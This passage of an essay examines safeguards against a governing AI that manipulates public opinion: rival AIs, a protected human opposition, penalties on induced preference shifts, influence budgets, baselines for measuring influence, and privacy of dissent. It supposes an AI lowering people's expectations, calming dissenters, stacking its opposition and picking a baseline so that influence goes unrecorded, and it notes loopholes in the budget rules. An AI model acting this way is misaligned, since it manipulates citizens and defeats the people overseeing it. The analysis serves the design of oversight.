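With several independent AI systems, people could hear a rival explanation of why they were unhappy. This also protects the link from conditions to belief, but only if the systems make different mistakes. If three systems each miss 10% of serious errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. If half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 5% of serious errors, and adding a hundred more systems with the same blind spot will not help. A shared blind spot is plausible, since Waight and colleagues found government-scripted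 text in a public collection that all developers can draw on.

Competition could make things worse. In Krueger's simulated news service, competition made the recommenders change their readers faster. Governing AIs that competed for approval might likewise compete to lower people's expectations. They would be better critics if people rewarded them for finding one another's mistakes, and if each had its own data and its own way of reaching the public. A slightly mistaken AI that licensed its rivals would probably approve the ones it found reasonable, which would be the ones that shared its mistake.

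### People whose job is to object

A protected opposition would be a group of people whom the AI could not dismiss and who had access to its records and a duty to look for faults. It would make speech safer for at least a few people, and if they explained what they found, their explanations would help others judge their own conditions.

Official critics can easily become a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar problem, in which people assigned to oversee automated decisions approve everything. It cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Its remedies include making people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons for agreement matters because agreeing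 is the quickest way to finish work if only objectors have to write a report.

Citizens learn little from an opposition that objects to everything, for the same reason that Leipzig's onlookers would have learned little from committed extremists. If the opposition could force an outside investigation of only five policies a year, it would have to choose which ones, and citizens could learn something from its choice.

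Somebody must also be able to act on what the critics find. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that people or institutions must keep the authority to revise an AI's goals, even if they delegate the checking, and that designers should specify who may do so. Without that authority, the AI could keep measuring commutes even after the opposition had proved that loneliness mattered. An AI that appointed its own opposition would probably choose thoughtful people who accepted its basic aims and leave out people who seemed like cranks, even though one of them might be right. Citizens could instead choose the members by lot, or let people who had voted against the AI's policies elect them.

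### Penalties for changing preferences

These safeguards let the AI influence most people but try to ensure that someone can still object. Engineers have also tried to limit the influence itself, which would help keep everyone's beliefs responsive to actual conditions.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did early work on this. They first trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, so that it could predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then defined "safe shifts", meaning changes that designers are willing to trust. One version allowed no change from the user's original preferences. The other allowed whatever change would occur if the recommendations were random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. Finally, they trained recommenders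 to maximise

appeal to current preferences + ν₁ × appeal to original preferences + ν₂ × appeal to preferences under random recommendations

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. If a system turned a cooking enthusiast into a follower of conspiracy videos, the videos would do well on the first term and badly on the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, giving the three terms equal weight. These are the results for systems that planned ahead:

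| | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty cost about 30% of the appeal to current preferences. In return, the system mostly showed people things they would have liked anyway.

Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their trained model instead, they estimated the unpenalised system's total at 8.91 rather than 6.33, and both safety measures as positive when the true values were negative. The model still ranked the systems correctly, but it overrated the one that manipulated people most, which would be a serious weakness if a governing AI used a similar model to check itself. The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, and real people change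 in more complicated ways.

Another approach is to remove the AI's incentive to influence people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) imagines a robot hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push him into the river. The robot's reward is calculated as though he had stayed on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way round. A governing AI's housing policy could similarly be scored as though residents' expectations had stayed where they would have been without its influence.

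An AI with no reason to change people may still change them by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to Krueger's news service, readers' interests still drifted, though more slowly. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on the total. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t, π the AI's way of behaving, and π₀ a baseline way of behaving to compare it with. The divergence at time t is the distance, d, between the preferences expected under each:

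Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The cumulative divergence from the start to time T must stay within a budget, B:

J = Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

The divergence must also stay below a cap, δ, at every step.

Suppose approval of a policy would have stayed at 40 out of 100 under the baseline, but an AI raises it by two points a year for five years. The yearly divergences are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which add up to 30 points of the AI's budget. If approval then stays at 50, the AI uses another 10 points every year. A lasting change in opinion would eventually exhaust any fixed budget, so the rule is strict over long periods. It is much weaker if the budget and baseline are reset periodically. With a new budget of 30 every five years and the baseline reset to current opinion each time, the AI could raise approval from 40 to 90 in 25 years without breaking the rule.

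Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far people may be from the baseline. An AI could therefore move them the full permitted distance in one step. Anyone who applied the formula to a society's average opinion would also miss influence on a few important people, such as the woman who set off the cascade in Kuran's example.

The budget also applies equally to true and false persuasion. If an AI published evidence that its own clinics were failing, approval might fall by 30 points, and this would count as influence. Kanwal and Tran add a separate requirement that an AI must not increase factual error in the beliefs behind people's preferences. That would forbid lies about the clinics, but it would not by itself let the AI exceed the budget by publishing accurate evidence.

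### Influence compared with what?

Both the penalty and the budget depend on the choice of baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues used simple simulated robots to show how this choice can go wrong.

If the baseline is the starting state, a robot has reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. An AI that used citizens' initial opinions as its baseline might try to stop them from persuading one another.

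If the baseline is a world where the robot never acted, the robot has reason to undo its own good work. It rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it. An AI might likewise teach people to read official statistics and then steer them back into ignorance. Flo points out in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter that undoing an effect isn't always bad. People would want an AI to correct a false impression it had created by accident.

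A third baseline is what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. This avoids both problems but misses delayed effects unless designers also project each action's later consequences. That limitation matters for schooling, which works almost entirely through delayed effects.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule: an AI may act only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. This protects every version of the person, but it often permits only inaction, which isn't an option for a government. Kanwal and Tran don't settle on one baseline for comparison. They suggest minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences contain harm, such as discrimination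 or addiction.

That flexibility would be dangerous if the AI were slightly mistaken. It could reasonably define the baseline as what people would think if they were well informed, and then estimate this from its own idea of what informed people think. It could then persuade the whole country and record no influence. A comparison community would provide a baseline that people could observe, which is a good reason to use the two safeguards together.

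### Privacy or a faster response?

Secret ballots and private rooms are meant to keep an AI from knowing things that might help it govern. The best case for letting it read more is that people suffer while it waits. A patient whose clinic has closed needs it reopened this month, and she gains little from an uprising in ten years that may kill a thousand people. Reading more could correct an AI's goals as well as its policies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) deals with AI systems that start with wrongly specified goals, and suggests continued learning of human preferences as one possible remedy. A system that kept learning could discover, for example, that it had undervalued neighbours.

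The best argument for privacy is that it helps correct errors the AI would not accept as errors. If the AI reads that people are lonely but still judges its policy right, it has an early chance to persuade them. Dissent it cannot read can grow until people are ready to insist on change. Asking people again does not always help, because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, someone whose preferences an AI has already locked in may just confirm them. Privacy also protects people from whoever later controls the AI's records.

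The balance depends on how many errors fall on each side. Suppose that a governing AI makes 100 serious errors and would willingly correct 80 of them once it knew that people minded. If reading lets it do so after one year instead of ten, the gain is

80 × 9 = 720 years of error avoided

It would defend the other 20. If reading also helps it calm the first dissenters, those errors will last longer, and the gain disappears once each lasts an extra

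720 ÷ 20 = 36 years

An AI with nearly perfect values would have few errors to defend, so letting it read hidden dissent would look better. But citizens would first have to know how good its values were, and a slightly mistaken AI would overestimate how good they were.

A compromise is possible, because an AI doesn't need to know who is unhappy to reopen a clinic. People could send complaints when they chose to, and their phones could add random errors to survey answers, so that the totals were accurate but no single answer was reliable. The AI then couldn't use those answers to pick out a person whose anger might start a cascade, but it could still test which message quietened a whole district. To make that harder, a separate body could hold the answers and publish only occasional national totals, which the AI would see when everyone else did. The AI would respond some weeks later than if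 it read everything, but by then citizens would know what it was responding to.
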